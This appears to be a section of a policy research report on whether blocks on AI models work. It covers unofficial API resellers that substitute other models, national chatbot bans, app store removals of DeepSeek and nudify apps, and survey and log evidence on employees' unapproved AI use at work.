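### Which model do blocked users get?

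A user who gets around a block may not receive the model they asked for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial resellers that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developer's regional limits. An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.

The researchers began with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model, 21, or almost a quarter, used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched elsewhere for the same web addresses and found 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the developers restrict access. Resellers can be cheaper than the official service, though, so some authors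 may have been trying to save money rather than get round a block.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular resellers. They used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. They checked 24 endpoints, each a named model from a particular reseller. Eleven (45.83 percent) failed the identity check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's.

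The gap in quality could be very large. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own service, but what was supposed to be the same model scored about 37 percent through the resellers. On harmful requests, some of the resellers' endpoints scored as safer than the official version, while the worst had nearly twice its harmfulness score.

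Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score could come from an unstable connection as well as from a cheaper model sold under a false name, and that a fingerprint gives a probability, not proof. The results cover three resellers during one period, and the other 14 may be better or worse. The 24 endpoints also included models from DeepSeek, which people in China can use legally, so not every failure involved a blocked model.

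Still, the audit changes how to count use that continues after a block. In the worked example in the theory section, a block stopped 70 of 100 units of work, and 28 of those returned to the same model by another route. Suppose all 28 went through resellers and 45.83 percent of them reached some other model. About 13 units would then be running on a different system without the user knowing, and use of the named model would have fallen by about 55 units instead of 42. A survey would miss this, because users would honestly report the model they thought they were using.

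That confusion would help a developer trying to keep its best model away from certain users. It might not help a government that blocked a model because it was unsafe, since the replacement could be worse. Safety tests of the official model would provide little information about the replacement, which might also lack any refusals or monitoring the developer had added. If the reseller does supply the real model, the developer sees the reseller's account and may not be able to tell who is behind each request.

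Resellers are also a poor option for anyone who needs a dependable supplier. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. A graduate student may accept that risk to finish an experiment, but a hospital would struggle to justify it. The block therefore probably constrains large organisations, which need contracts and invoices, much more than individuals.

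### Later blocks

Government bans on chatbots have become more common since the Italian case. Surfshark, which sells VPN services and so has a commercial interest in the subject, counted 14 government-ordered bans on ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek in 13 countries, but did not measure how many people stopped using the chatbots. The 2025 papers on Italy found effects on programmers' output and analysts' AI use that lasted through the ban. But both cover the same four weeks in 2023, and neither shows what a year-long ban would do.

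In July 2024, OpenAI also tightened its block on requests from unsupported countries, after continuing to detect traffic from China. The preprint data end in March 2024, so they can't show whether this worked. Zhang and colleagues' audit found resellers still advertising GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year after the change. OpenAI evidently hadn't stopped the trade, though it may have made real access scarcer or more expensive.

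Web traffic could provide a better measure of use by the general public. RAND (2026) used visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries to study competition between American and Chinese models from April 2024 to May 2025. That period includes the first months of government restrictions on DeepSeek. A researcher could compare visits before and after each restriction with visits in countries that imposed none. A sharp fall in recorded visits could overstate the fall in use, because people who use bypass tools can appear to be in another country, and website visits leave out people who use a phone app.

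### Would ordinary users do the same?

Programmers and scientists are unusually likely to get round a block because they have technical skills, or colleagues who do, and AI can save them hours of work. Bao and colleagues say their findings may therefore not apply to other occupations. They also cite research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions seldom stop committed users but may make access difficult enough to put off casual ones.

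Research on internet censorship in China suggests that people are more likely to get around a block when they lose something they already use every day. Chen and Yang gave some Chinese internet users tools to reach blocked websites, in an experiment that Kreitmeir and Raschky describe in their 2023 paper. Access alone didn't increase the users' demand for uncensored information. Demand rose only when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access. It seems that many people don't much miss a service they have never used. But Hobbs and Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, more of its users turned to bypass tools.

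On that reasoning, a block should reduce ordinary use most if it starts before a product becomes popular. China excluded ChatGPT from the beginning, so most Chinese internet users never got used to it. Italy acted four months after launch, when many people already relied on it. A chatbot may also be harder to give up than foreign news because it helps with homework and office work. The censorship research therefore probably understates how much effort people would make to get around a chatbot block.

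The alternatives have also improved. Italians who lost access to ChatGPT in April 2023 had few comparable chatbots to switch to, so getting ChatGPT back was worth some trouble. In 2026, someone who loses one chatbot can usually open another of similar quality within a minute. A ban on a single product would therefore probably reduce ordinary people's use of that product more than the 2023 evidence suggests, but hardly change how much they use AI overall.

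## App stores: removals and audits of what remains

People usually get new chatbots for their phones from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Either company can stop new downloads across a country without the developer's consent. But removing an app from a store doesn't turn off the developer's servers, so people who already have the app can usually keep using it, and everyone else can open the same chatbot in a browser.

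### What the stores check

Apple and Google review an app before they list it and again when the developer submits an update. They check, among other things, that it runs, matches its description and follows the store's rules on payments, privacy and content. Information the developer supplies about the content determines the app's age rating. After that, the stores depend heavily on complaints. In *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a Google spokesman said the company investigates when someone reports a violation. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the project as the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog.

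App store reviewers rarely examine an app's model, which usually runs on a remote server. They can try some prompts, but the developer can later switch models or loosen a filter without submitting a new version of the app.

Even an app's developer may not know what its model can do. In the April investigation, testers uploaded a photo of a clothed woman to an iPhone app that Apple's reviewers had approved under the name Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, and the app returned an image of her topless. The developer was using xAI's Grok model and claimed to have had "no idea" that it would produce such images. After the complaint, the developer tightened the moderation settings, gave the app a blander name and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+, but kept Grok.

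Governments can use the stores to reach developers they would struggle to find. Apple requires every app to obey the law wherever it is on sale. In *Communication Message*, a 2026 notice to a developer, Apple passed on a decision by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that the developer's app broke rules on personal data. Apple warned that if the developer didn't fix the app by 20 April, the ministry would declare it illegal and demand its removal from the Chinese store.

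### Apple's 2023 removals in China

On 1 August 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese store, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. China's rules on generative AI were due to take effect two weeks later. Many of the apps passed users' requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in China. Apple told the developer of one of them, OpenCat, that the app was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permit", Gizmodo reported.

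In this case, unusually, a store acted against apps because of the model they used. The apps were probably easy to identify because they had advertised their connection to ChatGPT. An app whose developer did not disclose the model would have been harder to identify.

Apple also removed a Chinese product, iFlytek's Spark, which had launched with much publicity on 29 June. ChatGAi Plus had been the ninth most popular paid app in the Chinese store until its removal, according to 9to5Mac (2023). TechNode (2023) reported that a source close to the regulators blamed the way the apps collected and used data, and expected their return to "take a long time".

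The removals took away an easy way to use ChatGPT from iPhone owners who had not yet installed one of these apps. Chinese users had few approved alternatives at the time, since Baidu did not open its chatbot to the public until the end of that month. Some people probably went without a chatbot for a few weeks, but the reports only count apps, so they don't show how many people stopped using them.

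### How Chinese stores check filings

China regulates app stores as well as apps. In September 2023 the CAC, the country's internet regulator, published its first list of registered app stores. The 26 entries included stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and Samsung, but not Apple's, according to The Star (2023). Apple still had a Chinese store in 2026, so its absence from the first list evidently didn't force the store to close.

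The stores check two kinds of filing that are easy to confuse. Every app, with or without AI, needs a general filing with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, new apps could not launch without one, and existing apps had from September 2023 to March 2024 to comply. After that, a store that hosted an unfiled app risked penalties. Tencent, Xiaomi and others began blocking new unfiled apps, and stores had to display each app's filing status, according to Business of Apps. Tencent extended the requirement to the small apps that run inside WeChat, its messaging service. Huawei lists the general filing among its requirements for developers. The general filing helps officials find the company responsible for an app, but it doesn't involve testing an AI model.

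A generative AI app also needs the filing or registration number described in the section on China's official records, and a store can compare that number with the CAC's published list. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes app stores as "deputised to verify compliance" before they list a service. But stores can't check every requirement before listing an app. The same guide notes that AI companion services need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, which a new app hasn't reached.

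Checking numbers should catch a developer who has none or has invented one, but probably not one who displays a genuine number for one model and sends requests to another. To detect this, a store would have to keep running fingerprinting tests like those Zhang and colleagues used on unofficial resellers.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's app became one of the most downloaded in the world in late January 2025. Privacy regulators in several countries soon objected to it, with quite different results in Italy, South Korea and Germany.

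| | Italy | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| New downloads | DeepSeek withdrew the app by 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek suspended downloads on 15 February 2025 | Continued, because Apple and Google refused to block the app |
| People who already had the app | Could keep using it | Could keep using it | Unaffected |
| Website | Stayed reachable | Stayed reachable | Unaffected |
| Outcome | Website adapted for Italians by January 2026; the app's return is unclear | App back in both stores on 28 April 2025 | Regulator preparing a complaint at the end of 2025 |

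Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, had never entered the Italian market and was not subject to EU privacy law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that officials found the app gone from both stores a day later, but the website still worked and people with accounts could log in. New registrations were limited, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks. The app also kept working on phones that already had it, according to Digital Watch's *Italy suspends DeepSeek AI app amid data protection concerns*.

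The Garante then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and criminal penalties. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, interprets the order as forbidding DeepSeek to collect, process or store Italian users' data until it had fixed the problems. A chatbot probably could not serve Italians without doing at least one of those things. Two years earlier, OpenAI had blocked every Italian internet address in response to a similar order from the Garante.

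Yet by January 2026 DeepSeek was customising its service for Italians. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had opened a separate case in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek gave users too little warning about false answers. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italian. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that journalists who checked the website in January found a longer warning already in place. The AGCM (2026) confirmed in April that the warnings had become permanent.

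One Italian regulator had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, while another was negotiating how its chatbot should warn them. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, says DeepSeek's service was reinstated after the company made data-protection commitments, which would explain the apparent contradiction. It is still unclear whether the app itself returned to the stores.

South Korea has the best figures on use. DeepSeek voluntarily stopped new downloads there after accepting that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025). The halt began on 15 February and left the website open, ARY News reported. People who already had the app could keep it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025).

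By then, much of the initial excitement had already passed. About 1.2 million Koreans had used DeepSeek on a smartphone in the fourth week of January, according to an analysis that PBS cited. But daily figures from another analytics firm, IGAWorks, fell sharply over the following week, as The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet* reported:

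| | 28 January | 4 February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek daily users | 191,556 | 74,688 | −61% |
| DeepSeek new installations | 171,257 | 20,452 | −88% |
| ChatGPT daily users | 605,574 | 739,957 | +22% |
| ChatGPT new installations | 30,971 | 26,985 | −13% |

All of this happened before DeepSeek suspended downloads. Government offices and companies had been banning the app at work, and some people had presumably tried it once out of curiosity. Anyone comparing January with March would wrongly attribute most of the fall to the suspension.

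Figures from just after the suspension are also hard to interpret. Some people may well have switched from DeepSeek to ChatGPT, but the figures can't show how many. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reported that ChatGPT's daily users rose 12.5 percent in two days, from 760,766 on 16 February, "the day before" the ban, to 855,979 on 18 February. Downloads had already stopped on the 15th, so the first figure doesn't show usage before the suspension. The 16th was also a Sunday, when fewer people would have been using ChatGPT for work or study. ChatGPT was also already growing, from 1.8 million weekly users at the end of January to 2.1 million in the week before the ban was announced.

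At the 4 February rate, the 72-day suspension would have prevented about 1.5 million installations, which is a rough ceiling. The true number was probably much lower because interest was fading. Even in China, where DeepSeek faced no such suspension, its average monthly downloads fell by more than 72 percent from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*.

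The suspension had a clearer effect on DeepSeek's privacy terms. By the time downloads resumed on 28 April, DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, named the four foreign companies that received users' data, and let users opt out of having their data used for training. The regulator could not yet confirm that DeepSeek had met one of its main demands, to delete the prompts it had already sent to a ByteDance subsidiary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

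In Germany, the regulator failed to get the DeepSeek app removed. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps, stop sending Germans' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek refused. On 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to consider her report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

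Apple and Google both refused to block the DeepSeek app, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp. Germans could still download it six months after her notice. Kamp planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' complaints procedures, and could then take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging complicated privacy disputes. It warns that a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the stores were the nearest companies Kamp could put pressure on. But if the stores may refuse whenever the law is debatable, her notice is closer to a request than an order.

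Neither Apple nor Google removed DeepSeek's app against the company's wishes in any of these countries. Apple was much more willing to remove apps in China in 2023, probably because it thought Chinese law left it little choice.

### Audits of apps that make sexual images

When an app store enforces its own rules, it has to find the apps that break them, whereas a government order identifies the app. The most thorough public tests of how well stores do this involve "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a sexual image, usually without that person's consent.

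Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their stores. Google bans apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (January 2026). The project's researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They used only the apps' free features and AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to image and video generators and asked the apps to undress her, and they tried to put her face on a picture of a naked body with face-swap apps.

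They found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, according to the analytics firm AppMagic, and the apps had earned $117 million.

AppMagic's figure of 705 million counts installs of these apps, and it greatly overstates how often people misuse them. Many are general photo or video tools, and the count includes people who only wanted to put a friend's face on a film poster. It also includes apps that put women in bikinis, and some that the researchers could not fully test because the relevant features cost money.

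Once Apple and Google had the names of the apps, each quickly removed more than half of those found in its store. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28, though the researchers counted 27, and Google removed 31. Evidently, both companies could enforce their rules but had failed to recognise the offending apps or had not searched for them thoroughly.

The Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise in April with a more systematic method. Researchers set up new accounts, entered seven search terms, including "deepfake" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. In Apple's store, 18 of 46 different apps could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of 49 in Google's. About 40 percent is a worrying share for someone who searches for those terms. It is weak evidence of how common such apps are among AI apps in general, because the researchers chose the terms to find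 this kind of app.

Both stores also helped people find nudify apps, by running advertisements for them alongside some search results and by offering autocomplete suggestions that led to more. The researchers found 31 of these apps rated as suitable for minors. After the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

The stores also earn money from apps they are supposed to reject, since they take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases. The apps in the April report had earned about $122 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share was at most about $37 million. That is too little, for companies as large as Apple and Google, to do much to explain why the apps remain available. Reviewing every app thoroughly would probably cost them more than they earn from these apps.

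Some apps also appeared to have changed under pressure by the April tests. DreamFace and RemakeFace, which had produced nude images in January, now only put women in bikinis. The researchers still considered this a breach of Google's rules. A lawyer for a third app, Reface, said Google had investigated after the January report and found that the app complied fully. The number of violations therefore depends partly on whether swimwear images count as violations.

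Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested a larger group of face-swap apps by hand. Of 155 apps, 109 could make nonconsensual nude images and another 16 refused only some attempts, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. The other 30, about a fifth, presumably refused every time.

Fake nudes made with face-swap apps are hard to prevent by choosing a safer model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the software learns a person's face and fits it onto an existing picture. The user can supply the nude picture, so the model never has to generate a naked body. The developer therefore has to check what users upload, and a store reviewer can test for that check in a few minutes with two pictures.

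### Grok and the limits of removal

Apple and Google were more lenient with the biggest offender. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to edit photos of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove both X and the separate Grok app, but neither company did. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then promised to stop Grok from making such edits. Regulators in Europe and California were investigating by then, so the threat of removal was only one of several pressures on X.

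*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) measured how people used Grok on X, which an app store audit can't do. In a sample of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated images, around 1,500, or 3 percent, produced a nonconsensual intimate image. Most of these conversations targeted a single person, and about four-fifths of the targets appeared to be women. Removing the X app from app stores would have made such requests less convenient for new users, but anyone with an account could still have made them on the website.

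The Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photos when the Tech Transparency Project tested it in April. But Uncensored AI, which sent its requests to Grok through xAI's API, was still producing such images that month. An app store would therefore have missed the problem if it had judged Grok only by its official app.

Like national blocks, store removals probably deter casual users most. A teenager who sees an advertisement for a nudify app may try it, but might never look for a website that does the same thing. Removing the apps and their advertisements could therefore prevent many fake nude images, even though the websites remain. The audits didn't measure this effect, because they counted apps and downloads and didn't track what people did after a removal.

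Removal from an app store is a smaller obstacle for a popular chatbot. A DeepSeek user in Rome or Seoul who couldn't reinstall the app on a new phone could open the website instead. Android owners can also install many apps from outside Google's store, although their phones may warn them against it. A programmer who calls a model through its programming interface, or runs an open-weight model on a laptop, doesn't need an app store.

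## Workplace surveys and network logs: do company allowlists hold?

An employer has more ways to enforce a list than an app store does. It owns the laptops, runs the office network, pays for the software and can discipline staff who ignore its rules. Even so, recent surveys suggest that between a fifth and two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. Logs from company devices and networks also show a lot of AI use through personal accounts, although most of these logs are collected by security companies that sell products meant to prevent it.

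### How an employer enforces a list

Companies usually combine several controls, because each covers only part of what staff do.

| Control | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Staff open approved tools with a company account, which the employer can monitor and close | Anything staff open with a personal account |
| Cloud model restrictions | An administrator chooses which models the company's cloud account may call | Calls from any other account, including a programmer's own |
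| Network filtering | A filter blocks the addresses of unwanted AI services | Phones on mobile data, laptops outside the company network, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Managed devices | The employer decides which programs and browser extensions staff may install | Personal devices, and short scripts that need no installation |
| Contract terms | Suppliers promise to disclose or switch off AI features, and staff agree to follow the AI policy | Whatever suppliers or staff don't disclose |

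Cloud model restrictions come closest to a true allowlist, because the cloud host blocks calls to any model the administrator hasn't permitted. But they mostly apply to software the company builds for itself, and don't affect a chatbot someone opens in a browser.

Many companies block only the chatbots on an exclusion list. Netskope, which sells network security software, reports that 90 percent of the organisations it monitors block at least some AI apps. It expects more of them to block every AI app outside an approved list, which implies that many don't yet. A company may therefore tell staff to use only approved tools while its network lets them open most others.

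Employers also have difficulty blocking personal accounts with network filters. An employee's company and personal ChatGPT accounts use the same website, so blocking its address would block both. To tell them apart, the employer has to inspect the contents of the traffic or install software in the browser.

AI agents are harder to spot than chatbots. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that a network filter can detect an encrypted connection but not which program on the laptop opened it. The connection may go to a content delivery network that also carries unrelated websites, or to a reseller with an innocuous name. A list of installed software won't include an agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of code. Watching for suspicious behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary programming tools also connect to remote services and run commands.

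Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that checks which AI service a program contacts and combines this with evidence from settings files and the computer's history. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, repeating the test five times. It found every agent in most of the runs and raised no false alarms on programs that behaved like agents but contacted non-AI services. Two simpler detectors that relied only on behaviour flagged all of those programs.

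The detector has large gaps, though. It can often identify a service only for one to five minutes after a connection, and it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. It also missed very short-lived agents and those running inside a Linux system on the same machine. The test covered only twelve agents on one computer, too few to show how the detector would perform across a company, but the gaps would probably be at least as large there.

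### AI inside approved software

An employee can also use unapproved AI without opening a new tool. A company may approve a word processor or a video-meeting service, and the supplier may later add a feature that drafts text or summarises calls. The software stays on the list, and the employer's filter detects the same traffic to the same address as before.

In Netskope's 2026 data for Europe, 64 percent of users used AI apps directly, but 95 percent used apps with AI features built in, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*. A list of approved chatbots therefore covers only some of the AI on a work computer, though the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many people used the built-in features or how many employers had approved them. An employer's best protection is probably a contract that requires suppliers to announce new AI features and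 leave them off by default, but someone at the company has to read the announcements.

Browser extensions cause a similar problem, because an extension that rewrites emails or summarises web pages runs inside a browser the employer has approved. At the average company, more than 15 percent of users had unauthorised AI extensions, according to Security Point Break's (2026) summary of a report by the telecoms company Verizon. An employer can prevent this fairly easily by letting staff install only extensions it has checked.

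### What workers admit

The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (2025), covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page).

The researchers asked workers who use AI how often they had used it at work "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Fifty-six percent answered never, 13 percent rarely, and 31 percent sometimes or more often. The widely quoted 44 percent combines the last two groups, and its base excludes the 27 percent of employees who never deliberately use AI at work. If everyone else answered the question, about 32 percent of all employees admitted to breaking a rule.

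This question covers more than the use of unapproved tools. Someone who pasted customer records into the approved chatbot would count, and so would someone who broke a rule once two years ago. Some respondents may not have been thinking of AI rules, since only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

The survey could also miss many breaches. KPMG warns that people may have hidden bad behaviour even though their answers were anonymous. Others can't say whether they broke the rules because they don't know them, and 56 percent of AI users said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

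Many of the later surveys come from companies that sell workplace technology or security, or from publishers that cover it. MarketingProfs reports one by the security news site Cybernews. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* and HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* both cover a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. TechRadar covered two more in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026).

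| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI users who had ever broken a policy or guideline | 44% |
| Cybernews, in MarketingProfs | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Lenovo, in HCAMag | 6,000 staff of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Use AI without the IT department's oversight | 20–33% |
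| Udinmwen | Office workers, reported June 2026 | Have secretly used banned AI tools | 66% |
| Hale | Workers, reported October 2026 | Use unapproved tools every month | 50% |

These figures don't form a trend. The differences between them probably come mostly from who answered and how the researchers worded the question. The highest figure in the table is for banned tools, but every banned tool is also unapproved, so in any single workforce the share who have ever used banned tools can't exceed the share who have ever used unapproved ones.

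"Unapproved" can also mean different things within one company. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. If that is 57 percent of the people who used such tools, about a third of all respondents had their manager's support and only a quarter used the tools without it. Senior people were the most likely to use unapproved tools, and an IT department will struggle to enforce a list against them because they set its budget. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 93 percent of executives and senior managers in the survey used unapproved AI.

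### What the logs count

Unlike surveys, network logs don't depend on employees' memory or honesty, but they usually record which account someone used, not whether the employer had approved it. The account type doesn't settle this, because a personal account can break the rules at one company and be acceptable at another that hasn't bought any AI tools.

Netskope's logs cover millions of its customers' users from October 2024 to October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026). Over that year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 percent. Some people used both, so each year's shares add up to more than 100 percent.

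The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over the year, but the number of AI users at the average organisation tripled. A company that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300 users, 141 of them on personal accounts, an increase of about four-fifths. For an employer worried about leaks, that increase matters more than the fall in share.

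Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Of the people who used AI services on company devices, 67 percent did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72 percent the year before (a figure given by DomainTools). Meanwhile, the share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices rose from 15 to 45 percent. If the account figures also apply to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI through a non-corporate account rose from about 11 to 30 percent.

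Verizon misstated one of these figures in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The release presents the 45 percent as use of unapproved AI, but the report describes them as regular users of AI, "authorized or not". An employee who used only the company's official chatbot would therefore be counted. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* traces both the 67 and 45 percent figures to Keep Aware, a company that sells browser security software.

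Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) counts conversations instead of people, using data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought. About 47 percent of AI conversations were under a personal identity and 53 percent under a corporate one. But 14.4 percent of the conversations under a corporate email address ran on a personal subscription, often a free one, which the employer didn't manage. That leaves about 45 percent of all conversations on a company licence.

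Customers of these security companies aren't typical employers. They may have stricter rules than most, or may have bought the software because they already had a problem. The vendors also benefit from alarming numbers, although Netskope reported a fall in the share of users with personal accounts. The logs leave out what employees do on their own phones, so they probably understate the use of personal accounts for work.

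### Many rule-breakers, little unapproved use

A survey that counts people can give a very different impression from a log that counts conversations, because some people use AI far more than others. In LayerX's data, the average user had 36 AI conversations, but half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5 percent had at least 144 each.

The two cases below assume a company with 1,000 AI users who hold a total of 36,000 conversations a month. In the first, half of them use an unapproved tool twice a month and the approved one for everything else. In the second, only the 50 heaviest users break the rules, but each holds 144 conversations a month and never uses the approved tool.

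| | Workers breaking the rule | Unapproved conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users, twice a month | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 2.8% |
| The 50 heaviest users, every time | 50 (5%) | 7,200 | 20% |

The first company would look ten times worse in a survey, but the second has about seven times as much unapproved use. The first company's list works well because 97 percent of conversations there use approved models, even though half the staff sometimes ignore the list.

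People on personal accounts made up 47 percent of users in Netskope's data, and personal accounts made up 47 percent of conversations in LayerX's. The two companies have different customers, so the match may be a coincidence, but the figures don't support the idea that most people on personal accounts use them only occasionally.

Conversations aren't an ideal measure of harm either, because asking a personal chatbot for a synonym matters much less than uploading a customer database. Netskope also counts cases of users sending sensitive data to AI apps against company policy. The average organisation had 223 a month, involving 3 percent of its AI users. Source code made up 42 percent of the violations, and regulated data, such as health or financial records, made up 32 percent. However, half of organisations had no enforceable data protection rules for AI apps, so much of this activity would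 have gone undetected.

### Does a good approved tool help?

Many workers say they use unapproved tools because the approved ones are missing or poor. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). Sixty-three percent thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if there was no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026). Workers may also give this reason to excuse something they would do anyway.

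Netskope's figures give a rough measure of how many people keep to company accounts. At the end of its study period, 62 percent of AI users had a managed account and 9 percent used both managed and personal accounts, so about 85 percent of people with a managed account used only that account. A year earlier, 84 percent did. The overlap grew at about the same rate as managed accounts, so newer users of company tools seem no more likely than earlier ones to use a personal account as well, although Netskope describes the growing overlap as a sign that company tools still lack features or convenience.

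This is encouraging evidence for supplying a tool, but it doesn't establish that the tool caused people to give up personal accounts. Some employees with a managed account had probably never used AI at work before. Others may have moved their personal use to a phone, where Netskope can't detect it.

The best academic data come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people through Denmark's official digital mailboxes in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses. They compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation.

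| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the measures below | 41% |
| Supplied a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7 percent with none of these measures to 28 percent with all three. The figures cover all chatbot use, approved or not, so we can't tell from them whether unapproved use fell. They suggest that if an employer buys a chatbot and says little about it, far fewer staff will use it than if the employer also encourages and trains them to. Many of the others may keep using whatever they used before.

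Humlum and Vestergaard treat these differences as descriptive, since enthusiastic workers may push their employers to buy a chatbot. But a firm's age, size and other recorded characteristics explained very little of its policy, which makes it less likely that the figures simply reflect different kinds of firm.

An experiment would settle the question better. Humlum and Vestergaard mention one in which researchers offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers, and take-up depended heavily on the firm. A company could run a similar trial by giving a good chatbot to a random half of its staff and comparing how often each half visits other AI sites. Most large employers already have the logs needed for that comparison.

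### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

KPMG found that employees were most likely to upload company information to public AI tools, or break the rules in similar ways, if their employer had banned generative AI. The share who did so was 67 percent under a ban, 56 percent under a policy that guided use and 33 percent with no policy. KPMG concludes that bans may be ineffective.

The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, which lowers the figure for employers without one. The percentages also appear to cover only people who use AI, and an effective ban removes people from that group. If a ban left 200 AI users in a company of 1,000, and a similar company with a guidance policy had 700, then at KPMG's rates 134 people would be misusing AI under the ban and 392 under the guidance. The company with the ban would have a higher rate of misuse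 but about a third as many people misusing AI.

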